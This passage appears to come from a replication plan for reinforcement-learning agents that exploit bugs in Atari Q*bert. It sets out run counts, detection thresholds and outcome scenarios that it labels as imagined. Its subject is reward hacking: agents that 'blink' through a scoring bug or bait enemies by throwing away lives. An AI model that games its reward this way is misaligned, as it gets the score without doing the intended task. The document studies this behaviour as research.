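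Episodes must also continue after a lost life. Players who watched the blinking video noticed that the agent threw away its spare lives by jumping off the bottom row, then finished the pyramid on its last life. Some training software ends an episode at the first lost life, and under that rule the agent could gain nothing from this strategy.

The reading for lives needs a separate check because the baiting signature depends on it. In the Intellivision version of Q\*bert, an emulator bug reported on MAME Testers took a life from the player at the start of each new level, which doesn't happen on the real console. Playing the baiting control on a real Atari 2600 and in the emulator would show whether they agree on the number of lives.

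The safest choice is the old library, version 0.9.1 according to the code's notes, with the original settings. After training, the researcher can replay every final network with repeated actions switched on. The replays take little compute and show how fragile each exploit is, but they can't show whether training under the new defaults would find an exploit.

### Configurations and number of runs

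Most of the configuration is known, so the researcher doesn't need a broad reference distribution. The plan below uses 56 training runs:

- 36 runs with μ at 50 and the other published settings
- 20 runs with the other five values of μ, four for each, because nobody outside the original team knows which value produced the baiting

The researcher takes the missing noise setting from the released code. If the code doesn't contain it, the researcher has to spread the runs over several plausible values.

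Each run takes 4,000 processor hours, so the plan needs 224,000. Shorter training would save money but could ruin the test. The original researchers also scored their networks after a fifth of the training, when the best of the three main runs had only 8,000 points.

A run counts as blinking if its final network meets the blinking signature from at least 3 of the 31 starts, and as baiting if it meets the baiting signature from at least 3. The threshold is below a majority because the original network succeeded in only 8 of 30 rollouts and would fail a majority rule.

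The original report makes no claim about how often training finds either exploit. The researcher adds the claim that at least one in ten runs with μ at 50 ends in a blinking network. In 36 runs, zero blinking networks would contradict this claim, 8 or more would support it, and 1 to 7 would leave it undecided. If the true rate were one in three, as in the original main runs, the chance of getting 8 or more would be about 95 percent.

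The blinking exploit also has a competence condition, because an agent must complete the first pyramid before it can use the exploit. The plan requires at least 24 of the 36 networks to complete the pyramid from at least one start. For baiting, at least 24 must survive long enough to meet Coily. A network that only baits never completes the pyramid, so the report should give the counts for both conditions together.

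### Three imagined outcomes

All the results in this table are imagined. They concern the 36 main runs.

| Imagined result | Verdict on blinking | Verdict on baiting |
|---|---|---|
| All controls work. Nine networks blink and two bait. | The same exploit recurs. The rate is 25 percent, with an interval of 12 to 42 percent, which supports the added claim. | The same exploit recurs. |
| All controls work, and 33 networks complete the first pyramid. None blinks. Four jump off lower cubes to kill Coily, lose a life each time and earn it back. | Not seen, with an upper limit of 9.7 percent. This contradicts the added claim but not the 2018 report. | A different exploit of the same kind appears. |
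| No network blinks or baits, though 30 survive long enough to meet Coily. The baiting controls work, but neither the recording with the pause nor the original network starts the blinking. | Uninformative | Not seen, with an upper limit of 9.7 percent |

In the second case, the four networks would be doing what the preprint described. A researcher who had read only the preprint would report that the exploit had recurred, while one working from the corrected paper would not. The blinking result in this case is also borderline. Counting only the 33 networks that can complete a pyramid would put the upper limit at 10.6 percent and leave the added claim undecided.

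In the third case, the researcher should look for the fault in the emulator before running more seeds. Replaying the original network takes minutes, so it makes sense to start training only once all the controls work.
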